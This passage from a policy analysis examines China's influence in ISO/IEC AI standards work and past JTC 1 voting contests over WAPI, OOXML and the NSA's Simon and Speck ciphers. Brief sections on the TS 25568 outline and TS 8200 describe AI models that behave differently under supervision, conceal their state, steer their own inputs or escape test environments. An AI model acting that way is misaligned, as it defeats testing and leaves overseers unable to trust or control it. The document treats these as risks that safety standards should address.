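People who see a coordinated bid for influence can point to government documents, in which Chinese leaders describe standards as a way to shape the rules of a new industrial era. SAC monitors the votes, CESI registers the experts, and local governments pay for results. According to SESEC's account of the Chengdu plenary, the Chinese delegation fulfilled "participation tasks", including a new group on neuromorphic (brain-like) computing with a Chinese convenor. In April 2026 CESI held a meeting in Beijing on international AI standards, where Huawei reported on SC 42 to competitors such as ZTE and Alibaba and to officials from MIIT, the market regulator and the Ministry of Commerce.

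Exovera found that in several emerging technologies, China sought influence through foundational documents, such as overviews and reference architectures, which later standards build on. SC 42 fits this pattern, as five of the 11 Chinese-led projects have "overview", "framework" or "reference architecture" in their titles. Defining a system's parts early on may influence which parts later standards regulate.

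The other reading takes the size of China's economy into account. The United States Studies Centre compared countries' leadership posts in ISO and IEC with their patents and scientific articles, and found that China had fewer posts than its output would suggest, while European countries had more. Members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, still held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. The centre admits that Chinese subsidies may inflate the numbers of patents and articles, which weakens the comparison. But even with a large allowance for this, China would remain a very large producer of technology with a modest share of the posts.

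On this view, Chinese companies want access to overseas markets, as other exporters do. Participants at the April 2026 meeting discussed firms that struggle with foreign rules and with standards that don't match their own, and concluded that standards had become critical for that access. The choice of overviews and frameworks may be innocent too, since they are easier for a newcomer to get approved than requirements that would cost other countries' companies money.

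The two readings can overlap, since a government can run a campaign to help its companies catch up. Other members of SC 42 need to know whether such a campaign changes how the Chinese participants behave in the committee.

SAC casts China's vote after the mirror committee has settled the country's position, and individual experts don't vote. A united Chinese vote therefore shows only that China followed the procedure.

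Experts in working groups are supposed to act in a personal capacity, so it would be more telling if Chinese experts pressed the same line there. Identical comments from rival companies would be good evidence of coordination, especially if they went against the companies' own commercial interests. No published set of comments shows this. The little that is public points to ordinary technical work, such as the new title that British and Chinese experts suggested for India's project on reliability.

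Chinese companies also disagree among themselves, at least at home. At a workshop in April 2026, experts reacted very badly to a draft national document on programming different AI chips together, because it demanded more than many large chipmakers could deliver. Such disputes suggest that a Chinese position has to be negotiated, but they may be settled before it reaches SC 42, so Chinese delegates could still act together there.

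Repeated agreement in public does not prove coordination. In October 2024 the United Kingdom and the United States objected to three of the same proposals, which would make them look more coordinated than China, but they may just have had the same doubts. China's silence at that meeting could reflect goodwill, indifference or a wish not to offend countries whose votes it would need later.

Most of the industry people in Exovera's study thought ISO and IEC rules were strong enough to stop any single country from gaining outsized influence across the system. They were much more worried about the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where China submits far more proposals than anyone else. Exovera still recommended watching individual ISO and IEC committees on emerging technology, because influence can vary widely between them.

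To block a standard, China would also need other countries to vote with it, and there is little sign of a group that reliably would. The mirror committee plans closer ties with the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and Russia. But India decided to vote against China's proposal on model training, and Brazil abstained on the Chinese-edited proposal in October 2024, as it did on the other five.

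## Have countries blocked or forced through standards in JTC 1 before?

Coalitions of countries have blocked standards in JTC 1, but in three well-documented contests no country did so alone. Coalitions defeated two texts from great powers: China's WAPI security protocol for wireless networks, and Simon and Speck, a pair of ciphers from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the third contest, Microsoft's Office Open XML document format lost its first vote in 2007 but passed in 2008 over the objections of several large developing countries.

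Then, as now, a finished draft needed two-thirds of P-members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes negative. The ciphers were voted on only as committee drafts, which needed two-thirds support if consensus was in doubt. The table counts P-members' votes for Office Open XML and all reported votes for the others.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
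| WAPI, March 2006 | 8 | About 28 | 22% | Failed |
| 802.11i (WAPI's rival), March 2006 | Not reported | Not reported | 86% | Passed |
| Office Open XML, September 2007 | 17 | 15 | 53% | Failed |
| Office Open XML, March 2008 | 24 | 8 | 75% | Passed |
| Simon and Speck, February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% | Failed |
| Simon and Speck, second draft, 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% | Reached two-thirds, but no consensus |
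| Simon and Speck, February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% | Failed |

### WAPI: China against the Wi-Fi standard

WAPI controls who can join a wireless network and encrypts the traffic. IWNCOMM, a private company in Xi'an, developed it to close security holes in early Wi-Fi. IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standard, had its own fix, an amendment called 802.11i. China planned to make WAPI compulsory at home, and foreign manufacturers would have had to partner with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to lecture slides from Stanford University (2006). China postponed the plan after the US State Department objected.

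SC 6, JTC 1's subcommittee on telecommunications, discussed the dispute in Orlando in November 2004. The Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Germany the following year. ISO had moved WAPI to a slower track, and China accused it of favouring 802.11i, InformationWeek reported. ISO and IEC eventually put both texts to a vote at the same time. Voting on the Chinese text, *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (ISO/IEC, 2005), ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006. The ballot used the fast track, which sent an existing document straight to the enquiry vote without drafting in committee.

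IEEE had no vote, but in January 2006 the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2006) urged countries to approve its amendment, reject WAPI and then work together on fitting WAPI technology into international standards. In February China's national body wrote to other members accusing IEEE of breaking ISO's rules, according to Updegrove's *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused* (2006), a post by an American lawyer who follows standards disputes. Some members complained about the intense lobbying.

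WAPI got eight votes, or 22 per cent, so about 36 countries must have voted yes or no, and WAPI would have needed 24 of them. InformationWeek reported that members objected in their comments that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed process, hadn't disclosed some of the algorithms, and had produced something apparently incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. Lobbying may have changed some votes, but a shortfall of 16 is large, and a security standard with secret algorithms would have been hard to defend whoever proposed it.

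China appealed to ISO, accusing IEEE of conspiracy and intimidation, according to Softpedia's *China Accuses IEEE of Conspiracy Against WAPI*. Despite the appeal, ISO and IEC published 802.11i that year, and the WAPI project ended on 16 April 2007, as Genorma's *ISO/IEC 8802-11:2005/DAmd 7* records. The dispute had begun 29 months earlier, at the Orlando meeting.

China had listed a technical report, a lesser document than a standard, as one acceptable outcome, but it withdrew that offer in China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) because IEEE wanted to attach conditions. China insisted on a full standard and warned that further obstacles would "hurt again the feeling of China". In October 2009 it submitted a new proposal. IEEE 802, the IEEE committee responsible for network standards, replied that China's evidence didn't show serious security holes in Wi-Fi. According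 to slides from IEEE 802 (2011), China then suggested replacing other IEEE security mechanisms, but sent the documents too late for a vote at SC 6's September 2010 meeting and had to resubmit them for June 2011.

From about 2012 China was mainly an objector. IEEE was sending many of its network standards to SC 6 for adoption, and China raised security concerns in a significant number of the ballots. IEEE usually replied that it knew of no specific defect and asked for details of an attack. Nikolich (2017), in *Invitation to attend IEEE 802 March 2017 Plenary Session*, called this exchange frustrating for both sides and invited the Chinese experts to present their case in Vancouver. In 2022 IEEE was still answering China's comments, this time on the final draft of a new Wi-Fi standard (Stanley, 2022). China's objections led to a lot of correspondence, but the Wi-Fi text still reached its final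 vote.

China still used WAPI at home after its defeat in ISO. As the 2006 ballot closed, 22 organisations, including Lenovo, Huawei and the four big telecom operators, formed an alliance to promote it.

### Office Open XML: a company with support in many countries

Microsoft took its document format to Ecma International, an industry association that could submit texts to JTC 1's fast track. Ecma submitted the format in December 2006, although ISO already had a rival standard, the Open Document Format. Twenty national bodies responded when JTC 1 asked whether the new text contradicted existing standards. The officials in charge decided to hold the vote anyway and leave the disagreements to a later meeting.

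While OOXML was on the fast track, JTC 1 grew from 30 P-members to 41, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Critics*. Malta, Cyprus, Lebanon and Côte d'Ivoire were among the newcomers. Updegrove's *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (2007) reports that nine of the 11 new members voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Without them, the vote would have been 8 to 14, or 36 per cent in favour. Their votes raised this to 53 per cent, short of the two-thirds needed for approval.

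Updegrove believed that Microsoft had urged the newcomers to join, but conceded that he inferred this from how they voted. Similar suspicions arose inside national bodies. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) mentions allegations of ballot stuffing in Sweden, which ended up abstaining.

The draft came much closer to passing the second test. Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) reported that 51 national bodies, or 74 per cent, voted in favour, so 18 must have voted against. If one of those 18 had abstained, the votes against would have been exactly a quarter of the total, which the rules allowed. The P-members' vote was the bigger obstacle, because five of them would have had to switch from no to yes.

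The first ballot produced 3,500 comments. Ecma answered them, and national delegations met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to go through about 1,000 issues. According to South Africa's appeal, reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), they discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 responses. They settled the rest by voting, a method they had approved by 29 votes to none. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, without seeing a final text.

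Ten countries, including the United Kingdom and Norway, changed their votes to yes, according to BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008). That gave 24 P-members in favour and 8 against. ISO (2008) attributed the change to the work in Geneva, which may well be right for some countries. Norway is a doubtful case, since its own mirror committee asked ISO to annul the country's vote.

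At least seven of the late arrivals were among the 24. Without them, the vote would have been 17 to 8, or 68 per cent, which was still enough to pass. Adding friendly members had failed to save the text in 2007, and it probably wasn't necessary in 2008, when the text passed because established members changed their votes.

China, India and Brazil had each announced a no vote in 2007, and China was not among the 24 countries that voted yes in 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa complained that multinationals could influence many national bodies and produce block votes that overrode legitimate objections. The heads of ISO and IEC replied that the countries had agreed to the Geneva procedure and had expressed their judgement of the text by voting, and they advised their technical boards to drop all four appeals. An appeal needed two-thirds of the votes on IEC's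 board to go further. South Africa's did best there, with 5 out of 14, according to Updegrove's *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (2008).

*ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces the 15 August announcement that the OOXML standard could go ahead. ISO and IEC published the standard in November, 23 months after Ecma submitted it. The appeals had delayed it by a few months. Afterwards, six ISO members questioned the organisation's relevance, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

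The newcomers also caused trouble in SC 34, the subcommittee on document formats, which many of them had joined. Its ballots failed automatically if more than half the P-members didn't vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007) records one such failure, on a proposed liaison with another organisation. Updegrove's *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007) reports that at one point only 7 of 38 members had answered a ballot, and that the secretariat warned the work would "grind to a halt". Some commenters on that post replied that attendance had been poor before the newcomers arrived, but an influx of members for one vote can still make unrelated work harder.

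Microsoft succeeded where China had failed partly because a government controls or influences its own national body, while a multinational has staff, customers and business partners in dozens of them. Governments took part too. When the American standards body set the US position in March 2008, its members voted 11 to 4 in favor, and NIST, a government agency, voted yes.

### Simon and Speck: allies against the United States

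The NSA published Simon and Speck in 2013 as ciphers for small devices such as door locks and light bulbs. In October 2014 it proposed that SC 27, the security subcommittee, add them to a standard on lightweight cryptography. Slides published by IACR, an association of cryptology researchers, suggest why a state would want this. If another country blocks products that use a cipher, trade rules favour the side whose technology is in an international standard.

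The Americans started from a strong position because two of the ciphers' designers, both NSA employees, became the project's editors and so handled the comments on their own work. The sides bore little resemblance to the usual alliances. In the first consultation, the United States and Russia supported the ciphers, and Germany and Norway objected. Later opponents included experts from Japan and Israel, according to The Japan Times (2017).

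Distrust of the NSA was one reason. Its delegates had earlier persuaded ISO to standardise a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which ISO removed after reports that it might contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness known to its designer. There were also technical objections, which a British delegate describes in Newcastle University's *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (2016). The ciphers were little more than a year old when the NSA proposed them, and SC 27 usually expected four or five years of public scrutiny. One version encrypted data in blocks of only 48 bits, which made it unsafe to encrypt more than roughly 100 megabytes with the same key.

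Some experts asked the NSA to prove that the ciphers had no backdoor. The NSA replied, correctly, that nobody can prove this for a block cipher, and that no cipher in the existing standards came with such a proof. Its critics then asked it to explain instead how the designers had chosen the number of encryption rounds. The NSA published a design document in 2017, but experts in the working group calculated from its figures that the safety margins were smaller than the NSA had claimed. The editors later revised one of their estimates and declined to say whether the NSA knew of unpublished attacks.

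Participants also disagreed about whether to poll countries or individual experts. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, the group polled countries on starting a draft. Three supported it, two opposed it and the rest abstained. Six months later in Tampa, the group polled experts on moving to the committee stage, and 8 were in favour and 16 against. Some participants argued that the Jaipur poll had been invalid because working groups are supposed to poll experts rather than countries. The two polls were on different questions, so they don't show that the method decided the result, but a country with many experts in the room has more to gain from a poll of experts.

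The editors responded to objections by removing the 48-bit versions in 2016 and all versions with a block size below 128 bits in 2017. In this case, the objections made the text stricter, which fits the view that consensus protects a committee from capture. The concessions also left the NSA with the versions least suited to very small devices.

In the first committee ballot, 26 countries abstained, so eight refusals were enough to keep support below two-thirds. The second ballot narrowly reached the threshold, but the group decided that sustained opposition remained and asked for another draft. Seven of the 22 votes were refusals, more than the quarter allowed at the enquiry stage, so the same votes would have blocked the project there too unless enough countries outside the committee had voted in favour. The third ballot failed. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted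 to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. SC 27 confirmed the cancellation three and a half years after the first proposal.

The working group added that it lacked the necessary confidence in the ciphers but was not judging their security. An NSA official told Tech Monitor that they were good ciphers with solid security. Despite this defeat, ISO and IEC published standards later in 2018 for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags, in a series that belongs to a different JTC 1 subcommittee. Blocking a technology in one subcommittee may therefore not keep it out of JTC 1 standards if another has a use for it.

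Companies played a much smaller part here than in the other two contests. The NSA had no network of customers who needed its ciphers, and its opponents were mostly cryptographers who could examine the work themselves. The opponents only had to persuade seven or eight countries that the NSA hadn't answered their questions, while most of the others stayed neutral. They didn't have to show that the ciphers were unsafe.

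### How far this applies to AI safety

Users could turn to 802.11i if countries voted against WAPI, and to the Open Document Format if they voted against Office Open XML. SC 27 already had other lightweight ciphers in its standard. If countries reject a standard for dangerous-capability testing, there may be no rival text to adopt. Opponents of any rules at all would then get what they want from a failed ballot, whereas China and the NSA needed a successful one. The cases are therefore better evidence on whether a powerful state can pass its own text than on whether it can block everyone else's.

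Companies' commercial interests may also be different for AI safety standards. Wi-Fi manufacturers wanted one standard so that their devices would work together, and rival software companies had reasons to fight over document formats. A safety standard mainly imposes costs on AI developers, so American and Chinese companies might both prefer a weak one. The dispute would then be between developers and everyone else rather than between the American and Chinese governments.

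The technical arguments would also be harder to settle. Cryptographers could check much of what the NSA told them by attacking the ciphers, and engineers can test whether two devices connect, but experts still disagree about how to measure some dangerous AI capabilities. The demand for proof that a cipher has no backdoor does have a close parallel in AI, because a developer can't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities that testers missed. A committee would again have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a country that distrusted the developer could keep asking for more.

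Under the 2026 rules, countries can no longer rescue a failed draft by changing their votes based on promised edits, because they would have to vote again on a revised text. Committee drafts also no longer go to a routine vote, so a coalition like the one against Simon and Speck might have to wait until the enquiry stage to vote against a draft.

Recruiting new members late is still possible, but it would have less effect in SC 42. If 11 newcomers joined and split as the newcomers did in 2007, blocking a new proposal would take 21 refusals from the existing 55 members instead of 19. In 2007 the newcomers made up more than a quarter of JTC 1's P-members.

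These three contests are also well known because the losing sides published their complaints, and journalists and bloggers obtained the vote counts. They are therefore better evidence about open fights over whole documents than about the gradual weakening of a text.

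## What has the committee written on AI safety, and has that text been weakened?

SC 42 has published documents on AI risk, testing and human control, but none sets a safety level that a frontier model must reach. A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons, unless a law or contract forbade it. There is little public evidence that China or anyone else weakened these documents. Most had little to do with frontier safety in the first place, and the one that deals most directly with severe harm began as a Chinese proposal.

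### What exists and what is missing

The table compares SC 42's work as of spring 2026 with six things that frontier safety standards would need to cover. The "published" column relies on the scopes in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue from the standards retailer iTeh.

| Need | Published | In development | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | A general specification on testing AI systems | TS 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI | Tasks, scoring, and rules on how hard testers must try |
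| Risk thresholds | Nothing | Nothing | A test result that would stop a release |
| Red teaming | Nothing specific | TS 42119-8 | No public draft shows which harms it will cover |
| Protection of model weights | Nothing specific | Guidance on security threats (27090), from another subcommittee | A set level of protection against theft |
| Loss of control | TS 8200, on controllability | 42105, on human oversight; TS 25568, on generative AI risks | Tests for models that deceive their operators |
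| Incident reporting | Nothing specific | A project on reporting AI incidents; 24970, on system logging | No public scope shows who must report what, or how soon |

No country is on record as proposing a standard on risk thresholds or on protecting model weights, so neither gap is the result of a lost vote. TR 24028, an early survey of trustworthiness in AI, puts the specification of "levels of trustworthiness" outside its scope. That was reasonable for a survey, but none of the later documents in the catalogue includes such levels in its scope.

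Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. SC 42 leaves most security questions to SC 27, JTC 1's security subcommittee. In 2024 SC 27 was drafting guidance on detecting and mitigating security threats to AI systems, according to SAC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), the form China used to propose TS 25568. General guidance on threats does not require developers to protect weights from a foreign intelligence agency.

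The committee knew about some of these gaps. In October 2024 Filip listed "Safety (in general)" among the subjects that the trustworthiness group still had to cover. The group was comparing its work with the EU's AI Act and with American and Singaporean frameworks, and making proposals to cover what was missing. Filip also said that one of the group's key issues was the need for verifiable requirements, which regulators could use.

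The documents closest to preventing serious accidents also have relatively low standing. Of the 41 documents whose scopes iTeh gives, 22 are International Standards, 6 are technical specifications and 13 are technical reports. The standards mostly cover terminology, data and management, and one includes guidance on labelling training data. TS 8200, which covers keeping control of an AI system, is only a technical specification.

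### What the main documents ask of a developer

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run a management system for AI and keep improving it. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a school that uses a chatbot to the company that trained the model behind it. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can leave out controls listed in the standard's annex if it justifies the omission.

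Suppose a developer finds that its model helps novices with several steps in making a pathogen. To comply with 42001, the developer has to assess the risk, choose a response, and have the responsible managers accept the remaining risk. An auditor can object if the developer skipped a step or ignored its own criteria. But the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use to decide that the remaining risk is too high.

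The standard is also meant to help organisations meet their legal and contractual obligations. If legislators set a legal limit on dangerous capabilities, a certified developer's management system would have to take account of it, even though the limit did not come from SC 42.

ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, contains only guidance, so a developer can't formally fail to meet it. It describes how to make risk management part of an organisation's ordinary work, and lets each organisation adapt the advice to its own situation. According to SAC's form, 23894 also has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and little detail on how to judge the consequences and likelihood of particular risks. ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessment, covers a system's foreseeable applications, which could include misuse, but it doesn't tell the developer what to do if the assessment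 comes out badly.

TS 8200 sets out a basic framework for the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers:

- whether an operator can observe the system's state and move it into another one
- how control passes between the system and a person, and what the transfer costs
- how to deal with uncertainty while control is changing hands
- how to verify and validate all this

The framework suits a self-driving car that hands the steering back to its driver. It works less well for a language model that conceals what it is doing, because an operator who can't observe the system's real state doesn't know when to take over. The scope also sets no maximum handover time or minimum success rate, so developers would have to choose their own. SC 42's later document on human oversight, 42105, extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring of AI systems in general, but only as guidance.

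**Functional safety.** The planned TS 22440 series belongs to functional safety, a field that does set measurable levels of safety. Its main standard, IEC 61508, has four. At the strictest level, a safety function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. TS 22440 would cover AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design or check a safety function.

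An engineer who used a frontier model to write code for a chemical plant's shutdown system might therefore have to meet strict requirements, but the safety level would belong to the shutdown system, not the model. If another user learned from the same model how to make a nerve agent, no safety function would have failed, and the series wouldn't apply.

SC 42's published specification on testing AI systems contains requirements. It applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI, and testers choose their methods based on the risks they have identified. A developer that hasn't identified biological weapons as a risk would have little reason to test for it.

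A planned standard on evaluating language-processing systems, 23282, takes a similar approach to measurement. The scope that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 approved in April 2024 includes requirements on how to carry out the measurements and on the technical resources they need, so SC 42 can evidently agree on binding rules for testing. However, 23282 measures whether a system's results are good enough for their purpose, and a model that gives excellent instructions for making a weapon could score well.

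### China's proposal on generative AI risks

TS 25568 is the best test of the claim that China dilutes safety texts, because its early text is public, China's standards body (SAC) proposed it, and the proposal form names Qing An of the AI developer Alibaba as project leader. The first risk listed is that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users cause harm without specialist training. The examples given are malware and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) knowledge.

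The proposal wasn't purely Chinese. Filip credits the trustworthiness group's roadmapping activity with developing it, and the group's roadmapping team issued the outline of the text in June 2024, so experts from other countries may have written some of the passages on severe harm. But SAC made the proposal in its own name, and the same passage on CBRN knowledge and malware appears in both the form and the outline.

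The outline, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, gives eight objectives for developers and users of generative AI. One is that generated knowledge should pose "no catastrophic threat" to people, society or the environment. The threats covered are making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information easier to obtain and helping with cyberattacks. The outline notes that generative AI can already discover vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

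Another objective is to avoid "uncontrollable model autonomy", of which the outline gives two examples. In deceptive reward hacking, a model learns to behave differently when people are supervising it, because this earns higher rewards in training. In auto-induced distributional shift, a model changes its future inputs and uses this ability for undesirable purposes, which might include steering what its users ask for.

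These are recognisable frontier safety concerns. The international proposal went further than China's national standard on AI risk management, which omits loss of control and biological weapons from its list of core risks.

But the outline has several weaknesses as a safety document:

- **Vague duties.** It states that generated knowledge "shall fully consider" its influence on society. Generated knowledge can't consider anything, and an auditor couldn't check whether a developer had considered something fully.
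- **Missing analysis.** The parts on consequences, likelihood, treatment and controls consist of headings with no text beneath them. They are where any real demands on a developer would have to go.
- **Testing.** It treats test data and the running of tests as the same sources of risk as in conventional AI. Yet if a model behaves differently under supervision, as the outline itself warns, a good test result may be misleading.
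- **Theft.** It also treats poor protection of the model as an ordinary risk. A frontier developer can't recall stolen weights, and whoever has them could remove the model's safeguards.

The division of responsibility is more debatable. The outline says malicious users are hard to manage at the model level, and gives the task mainly to the provider of the platform, service or product. It argues that no single party should be accountable for what such users do. Its table assigns responsibility for malicious use to AI providers and regulators, and doesn't name the developer of the underlying model.

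This makes practical sense because the company that runs a service can see suspicious behaviour and close accounts. It would also suit a developer that publishes its weights, as Alibaba has often done, because the developer can't control how others use them. But a model's developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, or decide not to publish the weights. A text that leaves the developer out could omit these safeguards, which work before anyone misuses the model.

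One line in the outline calls for generated content to align with "mainstream social values and objective laws", which has more to do with political control than with severe harm. Other countries might well want to remove that line. A comparison of drafts would then show the deletion, but it wouldn't make anyone less safe from biological weapons or loss of control.

After the internal ballot of 23 to 6 in September 2024, the formal proposal also succeeded. *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the work to 12 February 2025. The text became a committee draft on 8 May 2026, according to *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS. Neither page gives the result of the formal ballot.

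### Other proposals on powerful models

EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), published in April just before SC 42 met in Singapore, announced the country's red-teaming project, TS 42119-8, as the first international standard for testing generative AI systems. The project aims to set a common method for benchmarking and red teaming, so that two laboratories would test the same model in comparable ways. No vote count has been published, but the project's registration as an "approved work item" implies that it had already passed its first ballot.

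A common method would fill a gap, since a specification could at least require developers to disclose how hard their testers tried. But unless the specification also sets out what should happen after a bad result, a developer could presumably follow the method, find that its model gives useful help with a cyberattack, and release it anyway. Singapore's announcement concerns methodology and doesn't mention pass marks.

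Singapore also seems to have got red teaming onto the programme quickly. In September 2025 SC 42 had reserved the number 42119-8 for a document on testing systems that continue to learn after release, which it didn't expect to start for at least five years. Red teaming wasn't among the testing group's listed plans. Seven months later Singapore's proposal had taken the number. If a country with no frontier developer on the scale of the American or Chinese ones could do this, the lack of a standard on risk thresholds may be largely because nobody has proposed one.

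The September 2025 plan lists AI incident reporting as a new area but doesn't name the proposer. The definition of an incident would matter a great deal for frontier safety, because a definition limited to actual injuries would exclude a model's escape from its test environment if it harmed no one.

The plan also mentions AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The data group intended to look within 12 months at how agents' data should be managed, and the use-cases group wanted to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. Neither of these group plans mentions safety. No published title from 2025 or 2026 refers to frontier or general-purpose models.

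In July 2025, according to SESEC, China's mirror committee was working on a national document about evaluating the alignment of large language models, which usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The committee wants to turn more of its national documents into international ones, so it may propose this one to SC 42. Its usefulness would depend on whose intentions the evaluation uses and whether it tests for deception as well as offensive answers.

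### Has anyone weakened a text?

Showing that a text was weakened requires a stronger early version, a weaker later one, and some evidence that the change wasn't just better drafting. SC 42's drafts normally circulate only among members, so outsiders mostly have to compare scopes, document types and plans. The table gives the most informative comparisons.

| Subject | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
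| Functional safety | TR 5469, a report without requirements | TS 22440, a specification that includes requirements | Stronger |
| Measuring AI performance | TS 4213, a specification | 4213, planned as a full standard | Higher status |
| Generative AI risks | Scope and document type proposed in 2024 | The same scope and type in 2026 | None visible |
| AI systems that nudge people | Requirements, plus processes for self-assessment or audits | Requirements, without those processes | Mixed |
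| Evaluation criteria for trustworthy AI | On the committee's roadmap in 2024 | Not among the examples in 2025 | Possibly dropped |

The clearest change in either direction is in functional safety, where the text got stronger. SC 42 began with a report and moved on to a specification. In April 2024 it split the specification into requirements, guidance and examples. The members approved the split unanimously, and SC 42 recorded that the scope hadn't changed. This matters because the split could have been a way to move awkward requirements into the guidance. The functional safety group's plan for the following years includes possibly turning the series into an International Standard.

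None of the main safety documents has a documented downgrade from standard to specification. SAC asked for TS 25568 to be a specification from the beginning. The official announcement of the Singaporean project called it an international standard, while Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* reports its registration as a technical specification. The difference is probably loose wording, since the law firm uses both descriptions and there is no sign that Singapore ever asked for a full standard.

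The best example of a cut is still the removal of audit processes from the nudging standard in 2024. Other parts of that revision were harmless or even helpful. The scope, which had referred to the protection of "civil society or individuals", now covers individuals, groups and society as a whole, and the requirements for responsible design stayed. On this evidence, the cut made the standard less useful to anyone who wanted a ready-made audit procedure but didn't relax the requirements on developers.

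The change to the roadmap could matter more for frontier safety. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists two ideas from the foundational standards group: evaluation criteria for trustworthy AI systems (TAISEC) and a methodology for applying them (TAISEM). Neither is among the group's examples in the 2025 plan. The abbreviations resemble those of European schemes from the 1990s that graded the security of IT products by levels of assurance. If the resemblance is deliberate, SC 42 was considering something like graded levels for AI.

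That doesn't prove that anyone blocked these ideas. Both plans describe their lists as examples, and the 2025 list uses a different template. The ideas could have moved to the new joint group on conformity assessment, or the experts may have decided they were premature. Even so, an idea that disappears before it becomes a proposal leaves no ballot and no list of objectors, so deliberate weakening would be hardest to detect at this stage.

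TS 8200 and TS 25568 both count against the simplest version of the charge, that China uses SC 42 to keep safety off the agenda. China led the work on TS 8200, which is about controlling AI, and supplied its editor. It would be unlikely to do that if it wanted no international text on the subject. SESEC reports that in July 2025 the trustworthiness group of China's mirror committee was planning to push TS 25568 through to publication.

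A subtler version of the charge is harder to dismiss: a country that leads a document can help keep its demands modest, and the modest document can then stand in the way of a stricter one. If TS 25568 ends up as a list of risks with optional advice, opponents of a stricter proposal could argue that SC 42 already covers catastrophic misuse. China's choice of a specification containing guidance, rather than a standard with requirements, is consistent with this theory. It is also consistent with the ordinary rule that specifications are for subjects still under development. Six members opposed starting even a guidance document.

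The finished TS 25568 will allow a better test of whether the text has been weakened. Readers will be able to check whether it keeps the objective on catastrophic threats, and whether the previously empty parts on likelihood and controls now contain anything an auditor could verify. A change from "shall" to "should" would mean little, because the document was only ever meant to give guidance. It would be more worrying if the passages on CBRN knowledge and deceptive behaviour had been removed while those on copyright and social values remained. Even then, blaming a particular country would require finding the comments that led to the change.

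### Why the texts ask for so little

Most of the weakness probably comes from the committee's preference for documents that anyone can use. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature", and the scopes of many other documents contain nearly the same phrase. A limit on help with biological weapons would be irrelevant to a shop that uses AI to forecast sales. SC 42 could write a separate standard for the few companies that train the most capable models, but it plans to produce general documents that other committees can adapt to their own sectors. This also affects TS 25568, since the health informatics group has been looking into whether it needs requirements specific to healthcare.

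This explanation fits documents from every country. Groups with American, Irish and Japanese convenors have also produced general texts, so Chinese influence isn't needed to explain them. But SC 42 writes general texts by choice. The functional safety series shows that it will write for a specialised group when another committee brings the expertise and the result has an established market.

The science is also immature. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a draft amendment to the committee's basic vocabulary, was still adding definitions of "AI model" and "generative AI". It defined an AI model as a model used in an AI system. Members still voting on such basic terms were poorly placed to agree on how much biological assistance is too much. The empty sections on likelihood in the TS 25568 outline may reflect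 the same problem, though an outline leaves most of the work for later.

Immature science can't explain every gap. A committee doesn't need a theory of deception to require developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, or to require several people to approve any copying of model weights. Banks and laboratories already use similar approval rules to prevent theft. The lack of a proposal and the division of work with SC 27 better explain these gaps.

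Company lobbying is plausible but poorly documented. The proposed leader of TS 25568 was an Alibaba employee, and the outline spreads responsibility in a way that would suit model developers. At the mirror committee's meeting in July 2025, a popular opinion in the trustworthiness group was that the law should set the boundaries and that much else should be left to industry self-discipline and cooperation among the parties. Chinese companies and their American competitors would both have commercial reasons to take that view. However, SESEC doesn't say which members held it, and no published comment shows a company asking SC 42 to remove a safety requirement.

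The committee may also lack people who test frontier models for a living. SC 42 doesn't publish its experts' employers, so outsiders can't count how many come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the government institutes that test such models. The outline of TS 25568 offers some indirect evidence. It notes that a model might behave differently under supervision, but its section on testing doesn't address this. An experienced evaluator would probably have noticed the omission, and could have suggested checks for whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

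## Would the work be faster or stronger without China?

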